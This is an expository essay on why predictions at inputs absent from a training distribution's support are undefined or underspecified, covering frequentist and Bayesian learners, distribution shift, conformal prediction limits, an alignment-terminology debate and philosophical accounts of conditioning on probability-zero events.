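# Predicting at inputs never observed: what frequentist and Bayesian learners leave open, and whether a prior can settle it

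## What does it mean for an input to be unobserved?

In statistics and machine learning, predicting at an unobserved input means predicting what will happen under conditions that none of the available examples share. Each example pairs an input x, which the learner sees first, with an outcome y, which it must learn to predict. For instance, x might be a patient's age and diagnosis, and y whether the patient recovered. The learner can be a person, a formula or a neural network. If an x appears in none of the pairs, the learner must base its prediction on something other than an outcome observed at that x.

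An experimenter has a machine with a dial that can be set to 1, 2, 3 or 4. Each trial ends in success or failure. The experimenter ran 100 trials at each of the first three settings and counted 20 successes at setting 1, 40 at setting 2 and 60 at setting 3. Nobody has ever run a trial at setting 4. It is not obvious whether the 300 trials at the other settings justify the natural guess that the chance of success at setting 4 is 80%.

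The learner should return a predictive distribution, p(y|x), read as "the probability of y given x". For the dial, one number per setting is enough, the chance of success, because the chances of success and failure add up to 1. The training distribution is the process that produced the pairs, including both the choice of inputs and the behaviour of the machine. Here the experimenter planned a third of the trials for each of settings 1, 2 and 3 and none for setting 4.

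The support of a training distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. Meijerink, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes*, define it for medical readers as the set of values that the variables can take with non-zero probability. This works for discrete variables, but each exact value of a continuous variable has probability zero, so read literally, the definition would leave the support empty. The usual mathematical definition therefore includes an input in the support if every interval around it, however narrow, has non-zero probability.

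A frequentist learner treats the chance of success at setting 2 as an objective fact about the machine, the share of successes in an endless run of trials, and estimates it from the 40 successes in 100 trials. Statisticians judge such a learner by how far its estimates would be from the true chance if the experimenter repeated the experiment many times. A Bayesian learner holds degrees of belief over hypotheses. Its beliefs before seeing the data are the prior. It updates them with Bayes' rule, multiplying its belief in each hypothesis by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. These new beliefs are the posterior.

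*Deconstructing Bayesian Inference* (2021) explains that the Bayesian prediction is an average over the hypotheses, weighted by the posterior beliefs. Suppose a learner thinks the chance of success at setting 1 is either 20% or 50% and considers both equally likely. Its prediction is 35%. After one success, the weights become 2/7 and 5/7, and the prediction rises to about 41%.

### Three ways for an input to be missing

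Calling an input unobserved means only that it is absent from the data. Whether more data would help depends on why it is absent, and people often fail to distinguish between the reasons.

Sometimes an input is unobserved by chance. If the experimenter had chosen the setting for each trial at random, with a 1% chance of setting 4, then 300 trials would miss setting 4 about 5% of the time. A further thousand trials would almost certainly include it, since they would miss it only about once in 23,000 attempts. Setting 4 would be in the support of the input distribution even if the first 300 trials missed it, so a larger sample would solve the problem.

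Epidemiologists know this case well because they compare treated with untreated patients of the same kind, and sometimes a kind has no untreated members. They call the assumption that this does not happen positivity. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, use an invented table of 246 people, divided into four groups by two yes-or-no characteristics. All 15 people in one group took the treatment. The table could come from a population in which members of that group are always treated, or from one in which they go untreated 1% of the time and the sample was "unlucky", though at that rate a group of 15 would have no untreated members about 86% of the time. The counts are the same either way, and Zivich and colleagues point out that only background knowledge or assumptions can tell the two populations apart.

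Statisticians who analyse tables of counts make a similar distinction. They call an empty cell a structural zero if it must be empty for logical reasons, and a random or sampling zero if it just happened to stay empty. *Algebraic Bayesian analysis of contingency tables with possibly zero-probability cells* adds a third class for empty cells that could be either. The blank at setting 4 would belong to this third class for anyone who saw the counts without knowing the experimenter's plan.

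Now suppose the input is continuous, so that the dial turns smoothly between 1 and 3 instead of clicking, and the experimenter spins it to a random position before each trial. The probability of landing on exactly 2.5 is zero, as it is for every other exact position, including those that did come up. Even a very large sample can't be expected to contain a trial at exactly 2.5, and Zivich and colleagues warn that increasing the sample does not remove gaps of this type when one of the variables is continuous, like exact age or body mass index. A larger sample does tend to include trials closer to 2.5, and more of them. About 3 spins in 300 land between 2.49 and 2.51, and about 300 in 30,000. Those trials are very informative about the success rate at 2.5 if the rate does not jump within that range. This assumption is mild, but the data are not enough without it.

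The dial in the original example is a worse case because the experimenter's plan excluded setting 4. That setting lies outside the support, and no trial ever falls in its neighbourhood. Another 30,000 trials on the same plan would give very precise success rates for settings 1, 2 and 3 but no data at setting 4, which would require a different experiment.

Meijerink and colleagues describe this problem for a method that fits a model to patients who received an older cancer treatment and uses it to predict how patients on a newer one would have fared without it. Suppose the first group came from a hospital that does not treat tumours of the oropharynx, the middle part of the throat, and the second group includes patients with such tumours. The model takes tumour site as an input, but this site was absent from the data it was fitted to, so it cannot return a prediction. Now suppose the first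 group were all adults and the second includes teenagers. A model that treats age as a number will return a risk for a 16-year-old by extending the curve it fitted to adults. Both patients lie outside the support. The teenager is arguably the more dangerous case, because the model returns a prediction whose validity depends entirely on the shape of a curve that was never checked against data from teenagers.

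Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) make the same distinction in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*. They call inference at inputs in the support "interpolation", which ordinary assumptions such as smoothness make feasible. They call inference outside the support "extrapolation" and consider it impossible without an additional assumption made for that purpose. These terms differ a little from everyday usage. If the smooth dial never came to rest between 1.8 and 2.2, position 2 would be outside the support, and a prediction there would count as extrapolation even with plenty of trials on either side.

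In practice, an input can be possible but too rare to teach us much. Hospitals give penicillin to patients with a known allergy to it only by mistake, so the probability is tiny but above zero. Zivich and colleagues handle such cases by requiring the probability to exceed some small threshold. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* describes an example from New Zealand, where the researchers first asked what would happen if everyone who did not attend religious services began to. Only 2 to 3% of non-attenders take up monthly attendance in a given year, so even six waves of survey data and 62 background variables could not support an answer without heavy extrapolation.

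The same problem arises when language models are given unusual instructions. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) count an instruction as unsupported for a task if training never paired the two, as when a speaker of Indian English writes "revert" to mean "reply" but the word mostly meant "undo" in the model's training data. They add that a pairing with a tiny positive probability may still be "effectively unsupported" because it occurs too rarely in a finite body of text for the model to learn it.

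### Undefined and underspecified

Two complaints about the prediction at setting 4 sound alike but need separate treatment. The first is that it is undefined, because dividing successes by trials gives 0/0. The second is that it is underspecified, because several answers fit everything observed and more data of the same kind would not show which is right.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate the second idea with a system of equations that has more unknowns than independent equations. If we know only that a + b = 10, the values could be 3 and 7, or 5 and 5. Similarly, the dial could follow several rules. Each click might add 20 percentage points, so that setting 4 succeeds 80% of the time. The success rate might instead climb to 60% and stay there, or the machine might jam at setting 4 and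 never succeed. All three rules match the three observed rates exactly, and would still match them after a million trials at settings 1 to 3. D'Amour and colleagues call a machine learning training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on fresh examples from the training distribution. Such predictors can still behave very differently elsewhere.

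A shortage of data is a milder problem. If setting 4 had been left out only by chance in a random draw, the present counts would leave its success rate open, but more draws would settle it. Zivich and colleagues distinguish the two situations with the terms identifiability and estimability. A quantity is identifiable if perfect knowledge of the distribution behind the data would fix its value. It is estimable if we can learn that value reliably from actual samples. Under the experimenter's plan, the success rate at setting 4 is not identifiable.

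A prediction can be undefined without being underspecified. If an engineer knows that setting 4 disconnects the motor, the frequency formula still returns 0/0, but the chance of success is not in doubt. The case to watch for is the reverse, where a prediction is defined but underspecified. Any rule that assigns a number to every setting is well defined at 4, including the three rules above, which disagree. Pfister and Bühlmann deliberately accept an underspecified prediction in exchange for a defined one. They note that the ordinary conditional distribution of outcomes exists only on the support, so they posit a Markov kernel, a rule that assigns a distribution of outcomes to every input whether or not the training distribution reaches it. They describe it as "a well-defined albeit not necessarily fully identified function". Positing the kernel removes the 0/0 but leaves open which kernel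 is the true one, and they need a further assumption to narrow that down.

### Frequencies and beliefs

As a frequency, "the chance of success at setting 4" can mean two things, and each runs into one of the troubles just described. It can mean the share of successes among the experiment's trials at setting 4, but there were no such trials. It can also mean the share of trials that would succeed if somebody turned the dial to 4. That share may well be a fact about the machine, but the counts at the other settings don't settle it. One might therefore suspect that these troubles come only from treating probability as frequency.

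Treating probabilities as degrees of belief leads to the same two problems, even though a person can always be asked how confident they are. If a Bayesian learner is certain that it will never meet a given input, its belief about the outcome there is again a ratio with a denominator of zero. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024), which treats neural networks as approximate Bayesian learners, states that where p(x) = 0, p(y|x) = p(x,y)/p(x) is "simply not defined".

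Suppose the learner does allow for setting 4 and has a definite belief about it. Two such learners can agree exactly about settings 1 to 3, see the same 300 trials, and still expect different things at setting 4 because their priors differed there. Neither need have made a mistake in reasoning. In a thesis on what one should believe about the unobserved, de Canson uses the term "radical subjective Bayesianism" for the view that beliefs only have to meet the demands of logic, which both learners' beliefs do.

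### When the inputs change

An input outside the support never occurs as long as the inputs come from the training distribution. It can occur when people use the learner on cases from a different distribution, as they often do. This change is called distribution shift.

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides distribution shift into three categories. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. In label shift, how common each outcome is changes but the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same, as when a disease spreads but its symptoms do not change. In concept shift, the relation between input and outcome changes.

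Only some distribution shifts involve unobserved inputs. A customer who runs the machine at setting 3 all day has shifted the mix of inputs, but the 100 trials at setting 3 still give a good estimate for that customer. A customer who turns the dial to 4 has caused what *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) calls a support mismatch, in which the new distribution can produce inputs that the old one could not. If a bearing wears out and the success rate at setting 2 drops to 30%, that is concept shift at an input with plenty of data, all of it now out of date. Inputs can also be missing without any shift. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) discusses systems that work in the same conditions they trained in, where many situations are individually rare. A test for shift correctly finds none, even though much of the system's work involves situations with hardly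 any examples.

Most of the literature on learning under shift assumes overlapping supports, as Pfister and Bühlmann observe, and so leaves out the hardest case, in which new inputs fall outside the support of the training data. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) does include shifts beyond the training inputs, and attributes the failures it found there to the problem itself. It concludes that no method that learns only from the original data can guarantee that its error bars in that region will contain the true value as often as they should.

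In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Benjamin Plaut describes cases where a shift between training and use did harm. Neural networks that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals, and a self-driving car hit a pedestrian, in part because it could not identify someone crossing the street away from a crosswalk. Neither case necessarily involves an input of probability zero. Plaut's thought experiment comes closer. A robot learns to make coffee on a counter that only ever holds mugs and ingredients, but in use there is also a vase on the counter. Breaking the vase might be good, bad or neutral, and the training examples are compatible with all three. Plaut grants that adding vases to the training data would solve the problem for vases, but argues that no training set covers everything that might one day be on a counter, including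 things that did not exist when training ended.

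## Why do frequencies leave the prediction at such an input undefined?

At setting 4, the frequentist learner's formula, successes divided by trials, gives 0/0. Dividing a by b means finding the number c for which c × b = a, and when a and b are both zero, every number works, including 80% and 3%. Further trials on the same plan leave the fraction at 0/0, so it never approaches a long-run frequency.

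Reporting a range instead of a single number doesn't help. A method for computing a 95% confidence interval must produce a range that contains the true value in at least 95% of repeated experiments, whatever that value is. Here the method uses only the trials at settings 1 to 3, and the chance of success at setting 4 doesn't affect those trials. It therefore produces each range equally often whether that chance is 3% or 80%, so its ranges must include 3% at least 95% of the time and 80% at least 95% of the time. The same holds for every other value, so the range must on average cover at least 95 of the 100 percentage points.

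### Two descriptions of the same process

The 0/0 may be only a defect of the counting formula, since probability theory has a more general definition of p(y|x). It starts from the joint distribution p(x,y), the probability of each input and outcome occurring together. The conditional distribution is any function p(y|x) that satisfies p(x,y) = p(x) × p(y|x), where p(x) is the probability of the input. Suppose the true chances at the first three settings are exactly 20%, 40% and 60%, and compare two candidates for p(y|x).

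| Setting | Probability of the setting | Chance of success, version A | Chance of success, version B | Probability of the setting and a success together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 20% | 20% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 1/3 | 40% | 40% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 4 | 0 | 80% | 0% | 0% |

Both candidates satisfy the definition. Mathematicians call them versions of the same conditional distribution, and two versions may differ on any set of inputs with probability zero. Even if we knew the joint distribution exactly, it would give us no reason to prefer A to B.

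The distribution of the data fixes the conditional mean, or any other feature of the outcome distribution, only on the support, so Pfister and Bühlmann require an extra assumption for extrapolation. One common assumption is that the curve is a straight line, which gives a success rate of 80% at setting 4. Another is that the curve is periodic, so that its known part determines the rest. If the dial's behaviour repeated every three settings, setting 4 would act like setting 1 and succeed 20% of the time. Pfister and Bühlmann propose limiting how steeply the curve may change, which generally gives a range of values outside the support.

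A causal model describes what happens when someone sets the input. It gives the chance of success a meaning at every setting, as Pfister and Bühlmann point out, but the data don't determine that chance any better. In a drug study, for example, the curve relating dose to average response may exist at all doses, but without further assumptions the data identify it only over the range of doses that patients took.

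### The training loss has no term for setting 4

Many learners, including neural networks, adjust their predictions to minimize a penalty, called the loss, on the training data, rather than computing frequencies directly. A common loss is −log q(y|x), where q(y|x) is the probability the learner gave to the outcome that occurred. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.22 if that probability was 80% and 1.61 if it was 20%.

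*Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* rewrites the expected value of this loss as an average over inputs. With the constant part written out, it is

expected loss = sum over x of p(x) × [H(x) + D(x)].

H(x) is the loss that even a perfect learner would suffer because outcomes at x are random. D(x) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the learner's q(y|x) is from the true p(y|x):

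D(x) = sum over y of p(y|x) × log[p(y|x) / q(y|x)].

D is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. If the learner predicts 50% at setting 1, where the true probability is 20%, D is about 0.19. A third of the trials are at setting 1, so the mistake raises the expected loss by about 0.06.

A mistake at setting 4 does not raise the expected loss, because p(x) is zero there. Any learner that predicts 20%, 40% and 60% at the first three settings attains the minimum, about 0.62, whatever it predicts at the fourth. Infinite data would not change this, because as trials accumulate, their average loss approaches the expected loss, which contains no term for setting 4. The paper's conditions for recovering p(y|x) include infinite data, a sufficiently flexible network and training that finds the optimum, but the recovery extends only to inputs where p(x) is above zero.

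Squared error, or any other loss averaged over the training inputs, leaves the same gap. A trained learner still returns a number at setting 4, but that number must come from something other than the loss, such as the type of curve the learner fits or the random numbers it started from. In the same paper, 100 small networks trained on two inputs gave different predictions for the inputs in between.

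### Reweighting the data

Statisticians have a standard remedy for covariate shift, a change in only the mix of inputs. They weight each training example by the probability of its input under the new mix divided by its probability in training. Suppose a customer will run the machine at setting 3 for 80% of the time and at settings 1 and 2 for 10% each. The experimenter used each setting for a third of the trials, so a trial at setting 3 gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ (1/3) = 2.4, and the other trials get 0.3. The weighted average loss then estimates this customer's loss.

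Another customer plans to split the time equally between settings 3 and 4. Trials at setting 3 get a weight of 1.5. The weight for setting 4 would be 0.5/0, which is undefined, and there are no trials at that setting to apply it to. Without setting 4, the score covers only half of the customer's use, so two predictors that agree at setting 3 get the same score even if one is badly wrong at setting 4.

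Pfister and Bühlmann note that the covariate shift assumption is enough only if the new inputs stay within the support of the training inputs, and that otherwise predictions "can be arbitrarily wrong". The method is already unreliable when the probability is small but not zero. If the experimenter had used setting 4 once in a thousand trials, that one trial would get a weight of 500, and its outcome would determine about half of the total score.

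### Why continuous inputs are not hopeless

The argument so far seems too strong. Every exact position on the smooth dial has probability zero, so frequencies would be useless everywhere, even well inside the support. Reweighting does fail for a customer who always uses exactly 2.5, because that position has zero training probability.

People avoid dividing by zero by pooling nearby trials, such as those between 2.49 and 2.51, and computing the share of successes among them. As trials accumulate, the experimenter can narrow the window while the number of trials inside it keeps growing. If the chance of success varies continuously with position, these estimates converge to the chance of success at 2.5.

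Continuity also determines which version of the conditional distribution to use at 2.5. If two continuous versions differed at 2.5, they would differ throughout some interval around it. That interval has positive probability, so they could not both match the joint distribution. But a position outside the support lies in an interval of probability zero, where two continuous versions can differ.

Without continuity, pooling can still work on average. Suppose a defect makes the machine always fail at exactly 2.5. The learner will almost certainly never discover this, but its predictions for random new positions will be hardly any less accurate, because almost none of those positions will be exactly 2.5. More generally, even a very irregular relation agrees with some continuous one except on a set of inputs whose probability can be as small as we like. A learner can therefore do well on average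 while ignoring many kinds of irregularity, but its average accuracy is little evidence of its accuracy at any particular input.

### Guarantees on average and at each point

How much this matters depends on who is relying on the prediction. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient to expect a fall in blood pressure of 10 to 15 mmHg, with 95% confidence. The 95% could mean that such statements are right for 95% of all patients, in which case they might be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right often enough for older patients. It could also mean that the statement has a 95% chance of being right for someone with exactly this patient's characteristics, which is presumably what the patient wants to know.

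Split conformal prediction provides the average guarantee for any distribution. The researcher fits a model to part of the data and records how far its predictions miss on the rest. With 99 held-out patients, the researcher takes the 95th smallest miss and reports the model's prediction for a new patient plus or minus that amount. If the new patient comes from the same population, the model's miss for that patient is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the smallest 95. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though the range will then be wide.

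No useful method can guarantee coverage at each individual input without assumptions about the distribution. If a method guarantees 95% coverage at almost every input for every possible distribution, its prediction ranges must have infinite average length at almost every input that has probability zero. Barber and colleagues attribute the proof to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman.

Suppose a narrow band of body mass index contains one patient in a million, and patients in it respond to the drug in some bizarre way. A study of 300 patients has only a 0.03% chance of including any of them. The data will therefore almost always be the same as if the band were normal, and the method will give a patient in the band the same range. But the method's guarantee also applies to the bizarre population, so the range must nearly always include the bizarre response. The same argument works for any other response.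 *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the sharper result that when every exact input has probability zero, such a method must include every conceivable outcome at every input at least 95% of the time. A continuous input inside the support is then in the same position as setting 4 on the original dial.

A weaker goal is 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to use ranges with 99.5% coverage overall. The ranges then miss for at most 0.5% of all patients, and even if those patients all belonged to one such group, they would make up at most 5% of it. These ranges are very wide, but Barber and colleagues proved that essentially no method can do better than this kind of solution. Better results are possible if the guarantee only has to hold for a limited collection of groups, such as groups of similar patients,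 and Barber and colleagues construct a method for that case.

For a machine that either succeeds or fails, a range of outcomes would often just be "success or failure", so it makes more sense to ask for a range for the chance of success. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, showed that a useful range is hard to get even if it only has to be right on average over positions. If the dial is continuous and the machine succeeds half the time at every position, Barber's bound implies that any assumption-free 95% range for the chance of success must have an average length of at least 95 percentage points, no matter how many trials there are.

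After a million trials, the share of successes would be very close to 50% in every part of the dial. A machine with a 50% chance of success at every position would produce such data, but so could one that always succeeds at some exact positions and always fails at the others, if the two kinds of position are mixed so finely that every small stretch of the dial contains both equally. The second machine's chance of success at each position is 0% or 100%. We could tell the two machines apart only by repeating a trial at the same position, and positions on a continuous dial don't repeat. The estimate of 50% may well be right, but we can't establish that from the trials without assuming that the machine isn't of the second kind.

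Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, worked out how much repetition is enough. Suppose the dial has M equally likely positions and the experimenter runs n trials. If M is much larger than n², hardly any position comes up twice, and the dial behaves like a continuous one. If M is much smaller than n², the range can shrink towards zero, at best in proportion to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2). With a million positions and 10,000 trials, at least 99% of positions remain untried, but about 50 pairs of trials share a position. With 100,000 trials, the best achievable range is about a third as long, although about 90% of positions are still untried.

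Their method starts from a guess at the chance of success at each position, which can come from any model fitted to separate data. It then estimates the guess's typical error from the positions that came up at least twice and widens the range to match. The range is valid even if the guess is bad, but it is narrow only if the guess is good. The method works at unobserved positions that went untried by chance, because the repeated positions are informative about the error at others that the same random process might have selected. The range has no such guarantee at a position that the process never selects.

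### When can a learner succeed with every possible rule?

These results all assume that the inputs are independent draws from one distribution. Hanneke (2021), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, asked which assumptions about the inputs are necessary for learning. In the paper's basic setting, each outcome is a fixed function of its input. The learner sees the first n inputs with their outcomes and must then predict the outcomes for all later inputs. The learner succeeds if its long-run average loss approaches zero as n grows, whatever the function is.

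Hanneke found the exact condition on the stream of inputs under which some learner can do this, provided the loss is bounded. For any sequence of sets of inputs in which each set is contained in the one before and no input belongs to all of them, the expected long-run share of the stream that falls in each set must shrink to zero along the sequence. (If the share does not converge, Hanneke uses its upper limit.) Independent draws from a single distribution always satisfy the condition, and so do many streams whose inputs depend on one another.

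The stream of inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on forever violates it. The sets of numbers from 10 upwards, from 100 upwards, from 1,000 upwards and so on have no number in common to all of them, but the long-run fraction of inputs in each is 1. Every input is new, and because the function can be anything, the outcomes at earlier numbers don't constrain the outcome at the next.

The condition does not determine the prediction at setting 4. A dial with four settings satisfies it automatically, because a shrinking sequence of sets of settings must eventually become empty. If the customer starts using setting 4 at trial 301, Hanneke's learner will succeed once its training data extend beyond trial 301, but the experimenter stopped at trial 300. If nobody ever uses setting 4, a wrong prediction there is never counted in the average.

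Data also cannot establish that the condition holds. Hanneke proved that when there are infinitely many possible inputs, no statistical test can reliably determine, even with unlimited data, whether a stream allows this kind of learning, so we have to assume that it does.

### What "infinite data" means

AI safety researchers argued about the same issue in 2020, in the comments on John Wentworth's forum post *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*. Evan Hubinger had defined a training objective as outer aligned if every model that is optimal for it, given perfect training and infinite data, behaves as people would want. One commenter said that with infinite data there is no need to generalise. Wentworth replied that this was "just wrong". If a model is trained on one distribution and used on another, even infinite data from the first does not remove the need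 to generalise.

Wentworth took "infinite data" to mean an unlimited sample from the training distribution, and on that meaning the loss formula supports the objection. Hubinger meant all the data from both training and deployment (the model's use after training). On that meaning, the data would include setting 4 as soon as a customer used it, and a model with the lowest possible loss would have to be correct at that setting.

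Wentworth still objected that the optimal model might depend on how much of the data came from each source. Hubinger answered that when a model learns from labelled examples, perfect loss requires the right answer on every data point, however rare. This is correct when p(x) is positive and inputs relate to outcomes in the same way in both sources, since the loss then reaches its minimum only if D(x) is zero at that input. But Wentworth had already described a case in which the share of deployment data shrinks to zero as the total grows. An input found only in deployment then has no weight in the limit, as at setting 4.

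Wentworth's other counterexample was a medical scan that doesn't contain enough information to determine whether the patient has cancer. With infinite data, identical scans would appear with different diagnoses, and the proportions might differ between training and deployment. Suppose 30% of patients with a certain scan have cancer in the training data and 60% in deployment, and the scan is equally common in both. If a quarter of the combined data comes from training, the optimal prediction is 52.5%. If 98% comes from training, it is 30.6%. Including the deployment data ensures that the scan is represented, but the optimal prediction still depends on how much of the data comes from each source.

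Hubinger replied that the definition was meant to set generalisation aside, so that one could ask about the objective alone. Wentworth thought a good definition should separate generalisation problems from the rest, instead of giving sensible results only where those problems don't arise. In a later update to the post, Wentworth accepted that the others' definitions divided the subject reasonably, though the names seemed misleading.

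Hubinger then published *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), where a footnote explains perfect training and infinite data as optimal loss on every data point the model "ever encounters". A commenter suggested changing this to every data point the model could ever encounter, since otherwise a model could pass by memorising a finite list of answers. Hubinger declined, saying the stronger condition was unnecessary and was harder to define because it depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. Under Hubinger's condition, if nobody ever turns the dial to 4, a model that is right about settings 1 to 3 qualifies whatever it predicts at setting 4.

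## Can conditional probability be defined when the condition has probability zero?

Even the full joint distribution leaves the chance of success at setting 4 open. The fault might lie in the usual definition of conditional probability, the ratio formula. For an event A and a condition B,

P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

The ratio formula defines P(A|B) as P(A and B) / P(B). For example, if a card drawn from a full pack is red, the chance that it is a heart is 1/4 divided by 1/2, which is 1/2. Multiplying both sides of the formula by P(B) gives the product rule, P(A|B) × P(B) = P(A and B). When P(B) is zero, the ratio formula gives no value, but any value satisfies the product rule. This is why the two versions of the dial's conditional distribution could disagree about setting 4.

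### Answers that seem obvious

Many textbooks treat the ratio formula as the definition of conditional probability. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argues that the formula is instead an analysis of a concept people already had, and so could be wrong. If some conditional probability clearly has a value where the formula gives none, the formula is inadequate.

The least controversial example is the probability of an event given itself, which should be 1. Suppose a coin landed heads at noon. On the common view that the past is no longer a matter of chance, the chance at 12:01 that it landed tails is zero. The formula then gives no value for the chance that it landed tails, given that it landed tails. The same problem arises for degrees of belief. Someone who sees a die land on an odd number gives probability zero to its having landed even, but should still give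 probability 1 to its having landed even, given that it landed even.

Some philosophers reply that a rational person never gives probability zero to anything possible. Hájek objects that this would make an all-knowing being irrational, along with anyone who follows the usual rule for learning from evidence, since that rule leaves people certain of what they have learned.

When a quantity can take any value on a line, some of those values must have probability zero. At most two mutually exclusive events can have a probability of 1/2 or more, at most three can have 1/3 or more, and so on. Mutually exclusive events with positive probability can therefore be put in a numbered list, but a line has more points than any such list can hold. Hájek imagines throwing an infinitely fine dart at random at the line from 0 to 1. Given that it hit either 1/4 or 3/4, the probability that it hit 1/4 is "1/2,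 surely". Similarly, given that a random point on the Earth's surface lies on the equator, the probability that it is in the western hemisphere is 1/2.

One could try to save the formula by giving each point an infinitesimal probability, larger than zero but smaller than every positive real number. The ratio for the dart would then be 1/2. Hájek replies that nobody can say which infinitesimal each point has, because the proof that such numbers exist doesn't single out one system of them.

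These examples provide only a little of what a learner needs. Given that the dial is at 4, it follows from logic alone that it is certainly at 4. A fair coin in the next room still has a 50% chance of landing heads, assuming the dial doesn't affect it. Neither kind of reasoning gives the machine's success rate at setting 4.

### Taking conditional probability as basic

Hájek proposes starting from conditional probabilities and treating the unconditional probability of A as its probability given something certain. Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi both published axioms for this approach in 1955. Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, compares their systems. Popper's includes a product rule for three statements:

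P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) × P(B | C).

This makes P(A|B) meaningful when P(B) is zero, but does not determine its value. Easwaran notes that if P(A) is 1/2 and P(B) is 0, the axioms allow any value of P(A|B). John Kemeny showed that, for languages with finitely many basic statements, such a system amounts to an ordered list of ordinary probability distributions, no two of which give positive probability to the same fully described situation. To find P(A|B), we apply the ratio formula to the first distribution on the list that gives B a positive probability.

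For the dial, the first distribution could cover settings 1 to 3 and the second could cover setting 4. One learner's second distribution might put success at 80% and another's at 3%, yet the two learners agree on every unconditional probability and both satisfy all the axioms. A third learner might have no second distribution. Setting 4 is then "abnormal", and in Popper's system every statement has a probability of 100% given an abnormal condition, so this learner would give both success and failure 100% at setting 4.

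The axioms do limit how the values can be combined. Suppose the dial also has a setting 5 of probability zero, and a learner assigns success a probability of 80% at setting 4 and 20% at setting 5. If the learner considers the two settings equally likely given that the dial is at one of them, it must assign success 50% under that condition. The learner could just as acceptably change the 80% to 30%, provided it also changed the 50% to 25%.

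In Rényi's system, one specifies which events can serve as conditions. The early version allows some conditions of probability zero. Easwaran points out that the later version does not help with them, because any condition contained in a larger one must have positive probability given the larger one. For example, if "setting 1, 2, 3 or 4" is a condition and setting 4 has probability zero given it, then setting 4 can't be a condition.

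Lester Dubins proved in 1975 that every probability function can be extended to give conditional probabilities for all conditions except the impossible one, so a consistent set of answers always exists. But the proof depends on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assert that certain objects exist without constructing them. There can also be many such extensions, as the dial shows.

### Where the obvious answers come from

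Myrvold (2014), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, argues that the seemingly obvious answers come from symmetries that people choose to impose. The density of the dart's position, meaning the probability per unit of length, is the same everywhere from 0 to 1. Comparing the densities at 1/4 and 3/4 gives each point a probability of 1/2, given that the dart hit one of them.

Now let Y be the square root of X. X is 1/4 exactly when Y is 1/2, and 3/4 exactly when Y is √3/2, or about 0.866. The probability that Y is below a number y is y², so its density is 2y, which is 1 at the first point and about 1.73 at the second. Comparing these densities gives the first point a probability of 1/(1 + 1.73), or about 0.37, even though the experiment and the event are the same as before.

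The answers differ because they come from different approximations. If we allow a margin of 0.01 in X around each point, both intervals have a probability of 0.02. If we allow the same margin in Y instead, the corresponding intervals for X run from 0.240 to 0.260 and from 0.733 to 0.767, with probabilities of about 0.020 and 0.035. The two answers don't converge as the margin shrinks.

Myrvold considers a convention that would avoid the inconsistency. Whenever every exact value has probability zero, we could treat the members of any finite set of values as equally likely, given that one of them occurred. But suppose a number comes from a distribution with a very sharp peak at 1/2. Given that the number is either 1/2 or 9/10, the convention makes the two equally likely, even though 9/10 is far from the peak.

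The best-known example is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. Suppose someone picks a point at random on a spherical Earth and learns that it lies on the great circle through Greenwich and both poles. Half of that circle's length lies within 45 degrees of the equator, which suggests that the point has a probability of 1/2 of being nearer to the equator than to a pole. But about 70.7% of the Earth's surface lies within 45 degrees of the equator, and every point is on some circle through the poles, so it is unclear why learning which circle the point is on should change the probability from 0.707.

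Each answer again corresponds to a way of approximating the condition. A thin band of constant width around the circle gives 1/2 in the limit. A wedge between two meridians one degree apart is about 111 km wide at the equator and 79 km wide at 45 degrees latitude, and narrows to nothing at the poles. More of its area is near the equator, so it gives 0.707 however thin it is.

*A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* (2026) describes the general method as choosing a shrinking sequence of events with positive probability and taking the limit of the conditional probabilities. Different sequences can have different limits. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (2026) identifies another defect: no probability distribution can match these limits for every event. Given any band, the point is certain to lie in that band and in all the wider ones. A distribution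 that matched the limits would therefore give probability 1 to every band, and hence to the circle, which is all that the bands have in common. But the circle has no area, so its probability given each band is 0, and so is the limit. If we applied the method to every event, the probability that the point lies on the circle, given that it does, would be 0, which contradicts Hájek's safest example.

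We could insist on 1/2 by requiring conditional probabilities to stay the same when the sphere rotates. Myrvold shows that this works for circles, but it can't work for every condition. It fails, for example, if the condition is that the point lies on the equator at a longitude that is a rational number of degrees. Rotating the sphere by a rational angle moves these points onto one another, so they must all be equally likely. There are infinitely many of them, so each must have probability zero. But they can be put in a numbered list, so the usual axioms let us add up their probabilities. The total is zero, when it should be one because the point is certain to be on the list.

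Symmetries can also conflict with each other. In an example that Myrvold takes from Cian Dorr, a fair coin is tossed once a day through an infinite past and future. Suppose it landed heads on every day before today, an event of probability zero. If the tosses are independent, the probability of heads today is still 1/2. But it also seems that the conditional probabilities should not depend on which day we call today, and in that case heads has probability 1.

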